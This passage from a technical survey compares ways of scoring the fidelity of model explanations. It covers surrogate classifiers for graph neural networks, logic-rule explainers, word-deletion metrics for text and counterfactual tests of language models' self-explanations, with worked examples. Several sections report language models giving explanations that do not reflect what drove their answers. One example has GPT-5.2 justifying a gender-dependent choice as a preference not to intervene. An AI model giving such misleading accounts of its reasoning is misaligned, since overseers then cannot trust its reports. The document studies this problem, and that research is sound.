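Here $b_i$ is the classifier's prediction for input $i$, $e_i$ is the surrogate's, and $L$ is any measure of performance. A decision tree sorts inputs into classes, so the obvious choice is to let $L$ be 1 if the two labels match and 0 otherwise, which gives the plain agreement rate.

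Alternatively, we can fit the surrogate to the classifier's probabilities or logits and judge it by its squared error. $R^2$ puts this error on a standard scale:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (b_i - e_i)^2}{\sum_i (b_i - \bar{b})^2}$$

where $\bar{b}$ is the classifier's average output. A perfect surrogate scores 1, and one that does no better than always giving the average scores 0. A worse one has a negative score.

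The next table compares two surrogates of the same GNN, one fitted to its labels and one to its probabilities of "toxic".

| Molecule | GNN | Fitted to labels | Fitted to probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 1 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.12 |
| 6 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.08 |
| **Label agreement** | | **100%** | **67%** |
| **$R^2$** | | **0.41** | **0.98** |

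Each surrogate outperforms the others on the score that resembles its own training target. A paper that compares surrogates should therefore report each one's training target along with its scores.

$R^2$ also depends on how spread out the classifier's outputs are. If a surrogate's typical error is 0.05, $R^2$ is about 0.97 when the GNN's probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.30, but about 0.31 when their standard deviation is 0.06. A surrogate can therefore have a low $R^2$ despite small errors if the classifier gives nearly every input a low probability, which makes $R^2$ hard to compare between classifiers.

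Fitting a surrogate to logits gives more weight to confident predictions. In log-odds, a surrogate that outputs 0.99 when the classifier outputs 0.999 is as far off as one that outputs 0.09 when the classifier outputs 0.50. Users rarely want this weighting, although it may suit a classifier whose probabilities are nearly all close to 0 or 1.

### Three scores for the same surrogates

Balagopalan and colleagues wanted to know whether explanations are equally good for different groups of people. They used four datasets.

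| Dataset | Prediction | People | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| adult | Income above $50,000 | 48,842 | Sex (2) |
| lsac | Law student passes the bar exam | 20,427 | Race (5) |
| mimic | Patient dies in intensive care | 21,139 | Sex (2) |
| recidivism | Defendant reoffends | 6,150 | Race (2) |

On each dataset they trained a logistic regression and a small neural network, without giving either model the person's sex or race. They then explained both models with four methods. Two of these, LIME and SHAP, are local and fit a separate linear model around each person. The other two are global and each fit a single surrogate to everybody, either a sparse decision tree or a generalized additive model (GAM), which adds up a smooth function of each feature.

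They scored fidelity in three ways. The first is label agreement at a threshold of 0.5, which they call accuracy. The second is mean error, the average of the surrogate's output minus the classifier's, with the sign kept. The third is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Used as a fidelity score, it takes the classifier's labels as the truth:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(e_+ > e_-) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(e_+ = e_-)$$

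Here $e_+$ and $e_-$ are the surrogate's outputs for random inputs that the classifier labels positive and negative, respectively. A perfect ordering scores 1 and a random one scores 0.5.

SHAP reproduced every prediction exactly when it could use all the features, so it had no gaps between groups until it was limited to fewer features. Some of the other explainers' gaps were large. When LIME explained the neural network on the lsac dataset, its label agreement for the worst-served racial group was 21.4 percentage points below the average. The group with the worst explanations wasn't always a minority. On the adult dataset, it was the majority sex for three of the four combinations of classifier and global surrogate.

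The three scores often disagree about where the problem is. The table gives some of the gaps between groups, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Classifier | Explainer | Label agreement | AUROC | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult | Logistic regression | LIME | 2.4 | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| adult | Neural network | LIME | 20.6 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| mimic | Logistic regression | GAM | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
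| mimic | Logistic regression | Tree | 1.2 | 8.1 | 1.9 |
| recidivism | Logistic regression | GAM | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| recidivism | Logistic regression | Tree | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.2 |

On the adult dataset, LIME's explanations of the neural network look far less fair than its explanations of the logistic regression if we compare labels, but slightly fairer if we compare mean errors. This may be because the surrogate makes small errors that push predictions across the threshold more often for one sex, or because it makes large errors in both directions that cancel in the mean. Mean absolute error would help to tell these apart, but it isn't one of the three scores.

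On the recidivism data, the tree has a smaller gap than the GAM on label agreement and a larger gap on the other two scores. These differences are tiny, and few users would notice them.

A larger reversal appeared when Balagopalan and colleagues retrained the lsac neural network to reduce its bias. The tree then agreed with the network's labels slightly more often than the GAM did (96.9% against 96.6%), and its gap between groups in label agreement was smaller (0.8 points against 1.5). But its AUROC gap was larger (7.0 points against 1.4). Compared with the tree for the original network, the label gap had fallen from 7.4 points to 0.8, which on its own would suggest that the problem was nearly solved, but the AUROC gap had risen from 5.8 to 7.0.

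LIME was trained on the classifiers' predicted probabilities, while the global surrogates (the GAM and the tree) were trained on the predicted labels. A difference between LIME and a global surrogate such as the tree could therefore come from the training target as well as from the method.

### What AUROC adds

AUROC measures how well the surrogate separates the inputs the classifier labels positive from those it labels negative, regardless of the surrogate's threshold. Suppose a GNN gives four molecules "toxic" probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2, and a surrogate outputs half of each. At a threshold of 0.5, the GNN labels the first two molecules toxic, but the surrogate labels all four non-toxic. Its label agreement is therefore only 50%, and its mean absolute error is also poor, at 0.275. Yet its AUROC is 1, because it still ranks both of the GNN's toxic molecules above both non-toxic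 ones. Lowering the surrogate's threshold to 0.3 would reproduce every label.

A low AUROC can also reveal that a surrogate is poor even when its labels mostly match the classifier's. For example, the logistic regression on mimic predicts survival for 96% of patients, so a surrogate that predicted survival for everyone would agree with it 96% of the time. Its AUROC would be only 0.5, because it doesn't distinguish between patients.

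AUROC measures ranking only partially. It ignores the order of two inputs that the classifier puts in the same class, so a surrogate could swap molecules with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.55 without changing its AUROC. AUROC also depends on the classifier's threshold, which determines the labels used as ground truth. Balagopalan and colleagues describe it as threshold-independent, but that is true only of the surrogate's threshold.

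It can also be very noisy when one class is rare. The mimic test set has about 2,100 patients, and the logistic regression predicts death for only about 85 of them, or roughly 40 of each sex if they divide evenly. By a standard approximation, an AUROC of 0.85 based on 40 positive cases has a standard error of about 0.04. The tree's gap of 8.1 points is about one and a half times its own standard error, so it could be due to which patients happened to be in the test set. The deviations in the paper don't seem to cover this, because they come from five repeated runs, and the logistic regression's performance on mimic was identical in all five, which suggests that the test set never changed.

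A similar problem arose when Balagopalan and colleagues kept only ten MIMIC features that carry little information about sex. The gaps in label agreement fell to between 0 and 0.6 points, but the AUROC gaps for trees still reached 6.6. They attribute this to the classifiers predicting death for only about 3% of patients. When the classes are unbalanced, AUROC is worth reporting alongside label agreement, but only if the number of inputs in the rarer class is reported too.

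### Mean error and demographic parity

Demographic parity is a fairness standard that compares a model's average predictions for two groups. An auditor who can't inspect a classifier might use a surrogate to estimate the gap between these averages. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that the estimate is more accurate the closer the surrogate's mean errors are for the two groups.

The proof takes one step. Write the surrogate's output as the classifier's output plus an error, $e_i = b_i + \varepsilon_i$, and average over each group. The parity gap of each model is its average for group 1 minus its average for group 0, so

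$$\text{Gap}_{\text{surrogate}} = \text{Gap}_{\text{classifier}} + (\bar{\varepsilon}_1 - \bar{\varepsilon}_0)$$

where $\bar{\varepsilon}_1$ and $\bar{\varepsilon}_0$ are the mean errors for the two groups. Suppose a classifier gives men an average probability of 0.30 for a high income and women 0.13, a gap of 0.17. If the surrogate is 0.03 too low for men on average and 0.02 too high for women, its own averages are 0.27 and 0.15, and the gap looks like 0.12.

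The errors must be signed because positive and negative errors within a group can cancel, which absolute errors can't do, and errors that cancel leave the group's average unchanged. The same derivation holds if $b_i$ and $e_i$ are labels of 0 and 1, so it gives no reason to prefer probabilities over labels. The auditor only has to measure the error on the same outputs as the parity gap.

The gap in mean error between two groups can be small even when one group gets worse explanations. Suppose a surrogate's predictions are 0.2 too high for half of the women, 0.2 too low for the other half, and exact for every man. Both mean errors are 0, so the auditor would get the right parity gap even though the surrogate is wrong for every woman. Label agreement or absolute error is a better measure of which group gets worse explanations.

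Balagopalan and colleagues also simulated an admissions officer who relies on a model and its explanations. Larger gaps in fidelity led to larger gaps between men and women in the accuracy of decisions, and they estimate that over 200 of the roughly 60,000 yearly applicants to US law schools could get a wrong decision as a result. This is weak evidence about real decisions, because the simulation assumes that a poor explanation lowers the officer's chance of being right from about 93% to 90% when the model is right, and raises it from 65% to 68% when the model is wrong.

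### Rules that only give a label

Some explainers describe an entire graph classifier with logical rules, such as "a molecule is mutagenic if it contains a nitro group and a six-carbon ring". Such a rule is either true or false for a given molecule. It doesn't produce a probability to compare with the classifier's, which might be 0.97 for one molecule and 0.55 for another, so only accuracy fidelity can be measured.

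Armgaan, Dalmia and colleagues, in *GRAPHTRAIL*, build this into the search for rules. Their explainer, GraphTrail, selects the local patterns that contribute most to the GNN's performance and combines them into one formula per class, using "and", "or", "not" and "exclusive or". It looks for a formula $f_c$ that is short and has a low error:

$$\text{Error}(f_c) = \sum_{G \in D_c}\big(1 - f_c(G)\big) + \sum_{G \notin D_c} f_c(G)$$

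$D_c$ is the set of graphs that the GNN assigns to class $c$, and $f_c(G)$ is 1 if the formula is true for graph $G$ and 0 otherwise. The error is therefore the number of label disagreements, and each molecule counts equally regardless of the GNN's confidence in its prediction.

*Global Explainability of GNNs via Logic Combination of Learned Concepts* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2022) introduces GLGExplainer, which starts from explanations of single graphs. It groups similar subgraphs into "concepts", trains a small neural network to predict the GNN's output from the concepts present in each graph, then extracts a formula from that network. GLGExplainer's fidelity on test graphs was 0.96 on BAMultiShapes (a synthetic dataset), 0.81 on Mutagenicity and 0.85 on a network of hospital contacts.

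Those scores are for the small neural network, not the formula, which Azzolin and colleagues test separately against the true labels. Neither kind of score directly measures how often the formula agrees with the GNN, which a reader of the formula would want to know. The difference can matter, because in one version of their method the small network had high fidelity but the formulas extracted from it did not. The small network also outputs probabilities, so its probability fidelity could be measured even though the formula outputs no probabilities.

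GLGExplainer's formula can still reveal what the GNN learned. In BAMultiShapes, graphs with exactly two of three shapes belong to class 1, and graphs with all three belong to class 0. The GNN misclassified every training graph with all three shapes, and the formula also put that combination in class 1. Scoring the formula against true labels counts this match with the GNN as an error.

### Scoring the rules that users see

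Geng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LogicXGNN*, object that earlier scores apply to internal concepts, while users see example subgraphs that may represent those concepts poorly. They recompute label agreement by searching each test graph for the subgraphs shown to users. If exactly one class's rule is true, that class is the prediction. If no rule or more than one rule is true, the prediction counts as wrong. Their score also weights the classes so that common ones don't dominate the result.

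| Explainer | BAMultiShapes | BBBP | Mutagenicity | NCI1 | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLGExplainer | 31.1% | no rules | 39.0% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| GraphTrail | 79.8% | 50.0% | 65.9% | 60.0% | 35.4% |
| LogicXGNN | 82.7% | 85.3% | 81.4% | 73.8% | 74.2% |

NCI1 contains molecules labelled by anticancer activity, and IMDB contains networks of film actors. GLGExplainer's scores are far below its original 0.96 and 0.81, but several things changed at once, including the treatment of ambiguous graphs, which can affect fidelity a lot. Suppose a set of rules gives the GNN's label to 80 of 100 molecules, a different label to 5 and no single label to 15. Its fidelity is 80% if the evaluator counts the ambiguous molecules as wrong, and 94% if the evaluator leaves them out.

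GraphTrail scored 50.0% on BBBP in every run. A rule that always predicts the same class would get that score if the weights made both classes count equally. Geng and colleagues explain that GraphTrail gives rules for only one class, so any graph that matches no rule is assigned to the other class. Its BBBP subgraphs were all chemically invalid, so they could not match a real molecule. Without the weights, the score would have been the share of molecules in the default class, which could look respectable.

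On Mutagenicity, by contrast, GraphTrail's fidelity was about 66% both on its internal concepts and on the subgraphs shown to users. According to the paper's introduction, none of these subgraphs was chemically valid, but its results table lists 61.9% as valid. Either way, a chemist would reject many of them, which the fidelity score does not reflect.

LogicXGNN's lead may be partly due to the evaluation. Its rules can also match a graph through learned conditions on the atoms' features, whereas the other two explainers must match a subgraph exactly. Geng and colleagues also report the best of LogicXGNN's results from several decision tree sizes.

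LogicXGNN derives its rules from decision trees, which could supply probabilities as well as labels. More generally, an evaluator could give each rule a probability by averaging the GNN's probabilities over the training graphs that satisfy it. The evaluator could then measure probability fidelity, but this would test the rules together with the added probabilities, which users who see only the rules would not have.

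### Strong outputs and faithful rules

*Utilizing Description Logics for Global Explanations of Heterogeneous Graph Neural Networks* (Köhler and Heindorf, 2024) compares two ways of choosing a rule. Each rule is an expression in a description logic, a formal language for defining categories. For example, a rule might describe a node of type B that has a neighbour of type A and a neighbour of type C. Such a rule works as a yes-or-no classifier, so the paper measures fidelity as label agreement.

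One test used a synthetic graph in which the graph neural network (GNN) had to tell whether a type-B node belonged to a house-shaped pattern. One method chose the expressions that agreed best with the GNN's labels on a separate validation set. The other built small graphs from each expression and chose the expressions whose graphs produced the highest GNN output.

| How they chose the expressions | Fidelity | Highest GNN output |
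|---|---|---|
| Label agreement | 0.97 | 0.40 to 2.67 |
| GNN output | 0.50 to 0.51 | 11.89 to 12.52 |

Half of the type-B nodes are in houses, so a fidelity of 0.50 is probably no better than a constant guess. The expressions that produced the strongest GNN outputs were long and included connections that never occur in a house. They can help someone find spurious patterns, but they don't describe when the GNN predicts the class in ordinary data. A high GNN output for an explanation therefore doesn't imply high probability fidelity, which requires the explanation's outputs to match the GNN's.

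This evidence comes from node classification on one synthetic dataset. Köhler and Heindorf suggest extending the method to whole graphs by giving a graph the label if any of its nodes satisfies the expression. Their current rule language has no "or", so it can't express that either an NO<sub>2</sub> or an NH<sub>2</sub> group makes a molecule mutagenic. A rule that includes only one group would give a different prediction from the GNN on molecules that have only the other.

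### A faithful surrogate can miss the model's advantage

A high-fidelity surrogate may still leave out whatever makes the original model better than a simple one. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) tested this by fitting linear surrogates to neural networks and measuring fidelity as $R^2$. All the tasks were regression, so there were no class labels or class probabilities to compare.

On a dataset of medical insurance costs, the surrogate matched the network's predictions with an $R^2$ of 0.92.

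| Model | $R^2$ with actual costs |
|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.87 |
| Linear model trained on the costs | 0.78 |
| Linear surrogate of the network | 0.67 |

The surrogate lost the network's entire advantage and did worse than an ordinary linear model. Linear regression finds the linear model with the smallest squared error on its training data, so a linear surrogate trained on anything else would normally do worse. It is more useful to compare the surrogate's mismatch with the network's advantage. The surrogate left 8% of the variation in the network's output unexplained, and the network improved on the linear model by 9 points, so a surrogate with a fidelity of 0.92 could still lose that whole improvement.

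Eshbaugh found that fidelity was also a poor guide to accuracy on California house prices. The surrogate's predictions matched the network's with an $R^2$ of about 0.65 both in middle-income areas, which the network was trained on, and in the richest areas, which it was not. Yet the surrogate predicted prices worse than the network in the middle-income areas and better in the richest ones.

The fidelity scores are still valid, since fidelity is meant to measure agreement with the model rather than with the world, but this limits what a user can conclude from them. The same arithmetic applies to classifiers. If a GNN is right on 90% of molecules, a simple baseline is right on 85%, and a surrogate agrees with the GNN on 92%, the surrogate's own accuracy could be as low as 82%, which is below the baseline. Probability fidelity has the same weakness, because a small average error can still be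 concentrated on the molecules where the GNN outperforms the baseline.

An evaluator can check for this by measuring fidelity separately on the molecules where the GNN and the baseline give different labels. If those molecules make up 10% of the test set, a surrogate that agrees with the GNN on 92% of the whole set could match it on only a fifth of them.

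## Explanations of text classifiers and language models

An explanation of a text classifier's prediction can be a set of words from the text, just as a subgraph is a set of atoms from a molecule. Language models can also generate sentences that explain their own answers. For both types of explanation, some fidelity tests use labels and others use probabilities.

### Keeping and deleting words

*ERASER* brings together seven text datasets in which people highlighted the evidence for each label. Its two measures of faithfulness use the probability of the class that the model predicts for the whole text:

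$$\text{Comprehensiveness} = p^{\text{whole}} - p^{\text{deleted}} \qquad \text{Sufficiency} = p^{\text{whole}} - p^{\text{kept}}$$

For a single text, comprehensiveness and sufficiency are the probability versions of Fidelity+ and Fidelity−. The name "sufficiency" is confusing because a higher score means the explanation is less sufficient.

Suppose a classifier gives the review "Slow start, but a wonderful film" a 0.90 probability of being positive, and an explainer selects the word "wonderful". If the probability falls to 0.60 without that word, comprehensiveness is 0.30. If "wonderful" alone gets 0.97, sufficiency is −0.07.

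For explainers that give every word an importance score, *ERASER* averages the results for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words. The table shows some of these averages for film reviews and for e-SNLI, where the model predicts whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. "Attention" uses the weights the model gives to words as it processes them.

| Explainer | Reviews, comprehensiveness | Reviews, sufficiency | e-SNLI, comprehensiveness | e-SNLI, sufficiency |
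|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.437 | 0.389 |
| Gradient | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.180 | 0.472 |
| Attention | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.583 |
| Random | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.081 | 0.487 |

LIME is best in every column. On e-SNLI, the words with the most attention are less sufficient than random words. All the sufficiency scores on e-SNLI are poor, probably because its texts average only 16 words or word fragments. The top 1% or 5% of such a text is at most one word, which is a strange input for a model that compares sentences.

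### Counting label flips in text

*A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* compares these measures with two that use the predicted label. The first deletes only the most important word and records whether the label flips. The second deletes words in order of importance and records the fraction of the text deleted when the label flips, or 1 if it never does.

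Suppose deleting "wonderful" from the example review lowers the probability to 0.60, then deleting "but" lowers it to 0.52, and then deleting "film" lowers it to 0.47. The first measure is 0, because deleting one word doesn't flip the label. The second is 3/6 = 0.5, because the label flips once three of the six words are gone.

| Measure for text | What it compares | Closest measure for graphs | Better score |
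|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | Probabilities | Fidelity+ on probabilities | Higher |
| Sufficiency | Probabilities | Fidelity− on probabilities | Lower |
| Flip after deleting the top word | Labels | Fidelity+ on labels, for a one-word explanation | Higher |
| Fraction deleted before a flip | Labels | Number of edges deleted before a flip | Lower |

Neither flip measure corresponds to Fidelity−, since both delete important words instead of keeping them. For one film review in the study, LIME ranks best of four explainers on the fraction of words deleted before a flip and worst on sufficiency. The first measure uses labels and deletes important words, while the second uses probabilities and keeps those words, so either difference could explain the conflicting rankings.

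The study also measured diagnosticity, or how often each measure scores a real explanation above a random one. It used 8,000 pairs of explanations for each of three datasets and two classifiers, BERT (a neural language model) and a simpler convolutional network.

| Measure | Diagnosticity, BERT | Diagnosticity, convolutional network | Average model runs per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip after deleting the top word | 8% | 10% | 1 |
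| Fraction deleted before a flip | 68% | 64% | 39 |
| Sufficiency | 74% | 75% | 5 |
| Comprehensiveness | 77% | 76% | 5 |

The first measure scores only 8%, mainly because deleting one word rarely flips a label. This leaves most pairs tied, and a tie counts as a failure. Even counting each tie as half a success would raise the score to at most 54%, still barely better than guessing.

Comparing comprehensiveness with the fraction deleted is more informative, because both measures delete words in order of importance. Comprehensiveness does better by 9 to 11 percentage points and needs far fewer runs. The study suggests that the fraction deleted does worse because the model is biased towards certain classes. If a classifier predicts "positive" even for an empty text, deleting words from a positive review may never flip the label, however good the explanation is.

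### The counterfactual test

When a language model explains its answer in sentences, there is no list of words to keep or delete. In 2023, Pepa Atanasova and colleagues proposed the counterfactual test, which works as follows:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Insert a word into the question and ask again, this time with an explanation.
3. If the answer has changed, check whether the new explanation mentions the inserted word.
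4. If it doesn't, count the explanation as unfaithful.

The score is the percentage of label flips for which the explanation leaves out the inserted word. Insertions that don't flip the label have no effect on the score.

Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) object in *The Probabilities Also Matter* that this test treats a word's influence as all or nothing. It counts an inserted word as relevant if the word raises the probability of a class from 49% to 51%, but not if the word raises it from 1% to 49%, a change 24 times as large.

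They also point out that a model could get a perfect score by repeating the whole question as its explanation. The explanation would always mention the inserted word, but it wouldn't show readers which words mattered.

Their replacement, the correlational counterfactual test, uses every insertion. It measures the size of each change by the total variation distance between the model's probabilities before and after, and correlates this with whether the explanation mentions the word:

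$$\text{CCT} = \operatorname{corr}(TV_i, M_i)$$

$M_i$ is 1 if the explanation mentions the inserted word and 0 otherwise. The correlation is positive if the explanations tend to mention the words that changed the model's probabilities most. If they mention every word equally often, the expected correlation is 0.

In one example, the model is given a sentence saying that four horses are pulling a carriage and has to judge the statement that the horses are scrawny. Inserting "joyous" before "horses" in the first sentence changes its probabilities by a total variation distance of 0.7. The model then explains that the horses are joyous and therefore not scrawny. This strange argument counts in the model's favour because it mentions an influential word. Siegel and colleagues acknowledge that neither test penalises illogical explanations.

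### A reversal with two possible causes

Siegel and colleagues applied both tests to Llama 2, a family of open language models. These are the results for the largest version, with 70 billion parameters, when it answered before explaining.

| Dataset | Task | Unfaithful on the label test | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | Judge how two sentences are related | 29.3% | 0.411 |
| ECQA | Answer a common-sense question with five options | 24.1% | 0.083 |
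| ComVE | Find which of two sentences defies common sense | 70.0% | 0.172 |

The explanations for ECQA look the most faithful on the label test and the least faithful on the correlation. They tend to be long and repeat much of the question, so they mention most inserted words whether or not those words had any effect. Llama 2 was imitating 20 explanations written by people, and those for ECQA justify the right answer and rule out the others.

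The new test uses probabilities instead of labels, but it also penalises explanations that mention everything. That penalty alone can cause such a reversal, so the reversal does not by itself show that probabilities and labels lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose an evaluator inserts 1,000 words into the questions of each of two datasets, and 100 of the insertions in each flip the label.

| | Dataset A | Dataset B |
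|---|---|---|
| Mentions among the 100 flips | 76 | 71 |
| Mentions among the other 900 | 630 | 180 |
| **Unfaithful on the label test** | **24%** | **29%** |
| **Correlation between flip and mention** | **0.04** | **0.35** |

A looks slightly better on the label test but much worse on the correlation, as ECQA does compared with e-SNLI. Both scores here use only labels.

### Keeping the correlation but using labels

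In *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) separate the two changes. Their "phi-CCT" keeps the correlation but replaces the total variation distance with 1 if the label flips and 0 if it doesn't, as in the example above. They computed it for 75 models from 13 families, with several prompts and the same three datasets.

Across these settings, the label-based correlation explained 92% of the variation in the probability-based one ($R^2 = 0.92$), while the original label test explained only 9%. Most of the difference between the old test and the new one therefore comes from the penalty for mentioning everything. We can't determine from this overall pattern exactly how much each change contributed to the reversal for Llama 2.

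As with very confident graph classifiers, probabilities probably add little to labels here, because most insertions barely change the probabilities and those that flip the label often change them a lot. In one example from the paper, the model Qwen 2.5 gave "neutral" a probability of 99.8% for a pair of sentences. Adding the word "greyish" to the description of a building changed the prediction to "entailment", with a probability of 93.8%, but the model's explanation did not mention the word.

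The label-based correlation is also practical because it doesn't require models' probabilities, which many companies don't release. But both correlations depend on how often insertions flip the label. In the example above, dataset B's correlation is 0.35 when 10% of insertions flip the label. With the same rates of mention, it would be 0.51 if 50% did and 0.15 if 1.4% did, the rate for Qwen 2.5 on ComVE. A low correlation can therefore mean that few insertions flipped the label.

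To avoid this, the 2025 paper proposes F-AUROC. The evaluator asks the model for explanations of five different lengths. For each length, the evaluator calculates how often the model mentions words that flipped the label (the true positive rate, TPR) and words that didn't (the false positive rate, FPR). The score is the area under the best curve through these points, from 0.5 for uninformative explanations to 1 for perfect ones. With only one length, it would be

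$$\frac{1 + \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}{2}$$

which gives 0.53 for dataset A and about 0.76 for B, regardless of how many labels flip. Like the phi-CCT, it uses only labels. Siegel and colleagues found that larger models within a family had higher F-AUROC scores.

### Testing the tests

*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) checks whether such tests can identify a faithful explanation by editing facts stored in language models. For example, one version of a model is edited to treat Rihanna as a researcher and another to treat her as a lawyer. Both should answer "no" when asked whether she is a singer, but for different reasons. The explanation "Rihanna is a researcher" is therefore faithful to the first version and unfaithful to the second.

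Zaman and Srivastava measured how often each test gave the faithful explanation a higher score. Four of the tests alter the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, then measure the effect on the answer. Some versions of these tests record only whether the answer changes, while others use the change in the model's prediction score. Zaman and Srivastava compared the two kinds. The table gives results for Qwen 2.5 on two of their four tasks.

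| Change to the reasoning | Fact-checking, labels | Fact-checking, scores | Counting, labels | Counting, scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut it short | 0.030 | 0.752 | 0.082 | 0.468 |
| Replace it with dots | 0.008 | 0.824 | 0.047 | 0.432 |
| Insert a mistake | 0.074 | 0.493 | 0.150 | 0.579 |
| Reword it | 0.278 | 0.561 | 0.186 | 0.609 |

The continuous scores did better on all four tasks, but the comparison exaggerates their advantage because yes-or-no results often tie, and a tie again counts as a failure. If each tie counted as half a success, the 0.008 in the second row could be as high as 0.504.

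Continuous scores settle the ties, but several of them do no better than the 0.5 that a metric would score by guessing at random without ties. The best result in the table, 0.824, came from replacing the reasoning with dots on fact-checking with Qwen 2.5. The same test scored only 0.280 with Gemma 2, which means it usually ranked the wrong explanation higher. Rewording the reasoning was the most reliable test. It scored above 0.5 on every task with both models, but never higher than 0.609, and its lead over chance was statistically significant in only five of the eight cases.

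The counterfactual test scored 0.000 on every task. Zaman and Srivastava wrote most of the explanations in advance, so the explanations were unlikely to mention a randomly inserted word. If neither explanation mentions the word, the test gives both the same result. The score is therefore weak evidence of how the test performs on explanations that a model writes after seeing the word.

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) object more broadly, in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, that tests of this kind only check whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another, and that a model could produce its answer and its explanation through different internal processes. They propose comparing how much each input word contributes to the answer with how much it contributes to the explanation, although they call this a measure of self-consistency too. Using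 probabilities instead of labels doesn't answer their objection, because probabilities are also outputs.

### Open models as stand-ins for closed ones

Researchers who can't inspect a company's language model sometimes study an open one instead and hope that their findings also apply to the closed one. The open model serves as a surrogate, although nobody trained it to imitate the closed model. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, measured how well this works for eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families.

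Their main dataset, BoolQ, has 3,270 yes-or-no questions about short passages. For each question, they computed each model's log-odds of "yes" from its probabilities. They measured prediction fidelity with $r^2$, the squared correlation between two models' log-odds. It is more lenient than the $R^2$ in the previous section, because a surrogate whose log-odds are always half of the other model's still scores 1.

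The median for all pairs of models was 0.718, but it was much lower when they separated the questions by their true answers.

| Questions | Prediction fidelity | Attribution fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| True answer is "yes" | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| True answer is "no" | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| "Yes", and both models are right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| "No", and both models are right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

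Much of the models' agreement across all questions therefore came from agreeing on the answer. Two competent models both give high log-odds to most questions with the answer "yes" and low log-odds to most with the answer "no", and this alone produces a high correlation. Suppose both models' log-odds average +3 in the first group and −3 in the second, and each model's log-odds vary around those averages independently of the other's, with a standard deviation of 1.5. If the groups are equally large, $r^2$ is 0.64 overall but 0 within each group.

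So a probability-based score can mostly reflect agreement on labels, even though it is meant to capture more. The lower values within each group don't mean that the surrogate's errors are larger there, because, as with $R^2$, the same errors give a lower score when the outputs are less spread out. This especially affects the last two rows, where both models' log-odds must be on the same side of zero. Chlenski and colleagues present those rows only as a diagnostic.

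Label agreement has a similar problem. If two models are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions, they must agree on at least 80%, even if they work in completely different ways. An evaluator can instead take the questions one model gets wrong and check how often the other gets them wrong too.

Attribution fidelity tests more directly whether an explanation carries over from one model to another. Chlenski and colleagues deleted one sentence at a time from each prompt, recorded the change in log-odds, and correlated these changes between models. Separating the questions by answer gave a similar result, because using the change in log-odds removes the difference between "yes" and "no" questions. When they deleted single words instead, the median attribution fidelity fell to 0.168, while prediction fidelity was still 0.719. A surrogate can therefore predict another model's answers well without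 reliably identifying which words influenced them.

A surrogate can still be useful for some questions. On the third of questions where one passage sentence strongly supported its own answer, the open model Qwen 2.5-14B was 82% accurate at identifying the sentence that most influenced GPT-4o. Random choice would be 29% accurate, and a simple word-overlap method was 63% accurate. On the other questions, Qwen was only 47% accurate.

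The study excluded the Claude and GPT-5 families because their providers don't release probabilities. Evaluators of such models usually have to rely on labels.

### Predicting a model's answers from its explanations

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, judge an explanation by whether it helps someone predict what the model will do next. They give a language model a description of, say, a patient, and ask whether the patient has heart disease and why. A second model, the predictor, then sees a similar patient and guesses what the first model will answer, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is

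$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

where NSG stands for "normalized simulatability gain" and accuracy means agreement with the first model's answers. If the explanation raises the predictor's accuracy from 80% to 86%, it removes 6 of the 20 percentage points of error, so NSG is 0.30.

This is a form of accuracy fidelity in which the predictor and the explanation together act as a surrogate. The formula has the same structure as Cohen's kappa, but it corrects for what the predictor could get right without the explanation rather than for chance agreement. The similar patients come from real datasets and differ from the original in at most two characteristics, which avoids the unnatural sentences that random insertions produce.

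Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of questions. Explanations helped for every model, with an NSG between 11% and 37%. But 5% to 15% of explanations were "highly misleading", meaning that all five predictors guessed wrong. In one example, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue straight and kill four men rather than swerve into four women. It explained that it preferred not to intervene, but chose to swerve when the researchers swapped the genders.

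A plausible explanation might help the predictor even if it was unrelated to the model's reasoning. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations did better in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, which is evidence that models have some knowledge of their own decisions. But the substitutes still achieved about 90% of the original gain, so most of the benefit came from information that another model could provide.

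NSG also depends on how consistently a model answers. Mayne and colleagues recorded one answer per question, and a single answer from a model that says "yes" 55% of the time is hard to predict even with a perfect explanation. They measured an NSG of 36% for Qwen3-32B and estimated that a predictor who always knew the most likely answer would reach only 78%. An evaluator could reduce this problem by asking each question many times and having the predictor estimate the share of "yes" answers. This would measure a form of probability fidelity without requiring access to the model's internal probabilities.
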